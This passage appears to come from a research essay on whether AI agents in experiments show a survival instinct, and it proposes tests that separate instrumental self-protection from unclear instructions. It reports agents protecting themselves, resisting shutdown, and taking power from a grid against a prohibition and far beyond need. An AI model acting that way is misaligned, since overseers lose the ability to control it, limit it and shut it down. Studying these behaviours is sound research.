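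Instrumental reasoning, in which an agent protects itself in order to reach some other goal, is harder to find in these experiments. Masumori and Ikegami's two agents have no other goal, and Mohammadi and Yavari make survival itself the goal. Agents that took power from the grid were partly following instructions, although they ignored a prohibition and took much more than they needed. To test for instrumental reasoning, researchers could give an agent a task and then tell it that the task is complete, or that another agent will finish it. An agent that wanted to survive only for the sake of the task should then stop protecting itself.

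Unclear instructions could explain some of the rest. The order to get the treasure doesn't specify whether the agent's operators would accept its death, or whether it could reach the treasure before the poison killed it, so the model has to guess, as it does in the coin game, where the rules didn't cover an unpaid debt. If agents nearly always obeyed once the prompt specified both, we would have little reason to suspect a survival instinct. The same issue arises in tests of whether models resist being shut down, and results are mixed on whether clear instructions remove the behaviour. In the task with two goods, a hint to balance them improved performance but didn't prevent every failure, so unclear instructions probably don't explain all the failures there.

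These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to different models. None of them requires the agent to work out how much safety it needs. To test whether a model does this, researchers could combine a limited goal with random losses, permanent failure at zero and a small penalty for every unit held in reserve. They could then calculate the best reserve and compare it with the model's. They could also make the odds slightly worse. The same change meant that the gambler with an advantage needed about five times the reserve for the same protection. A model taking precautions should build a larger reserve after the change and stop once it has enough. There would be no reason to expect either from a model that was only repeating its earlier answers.
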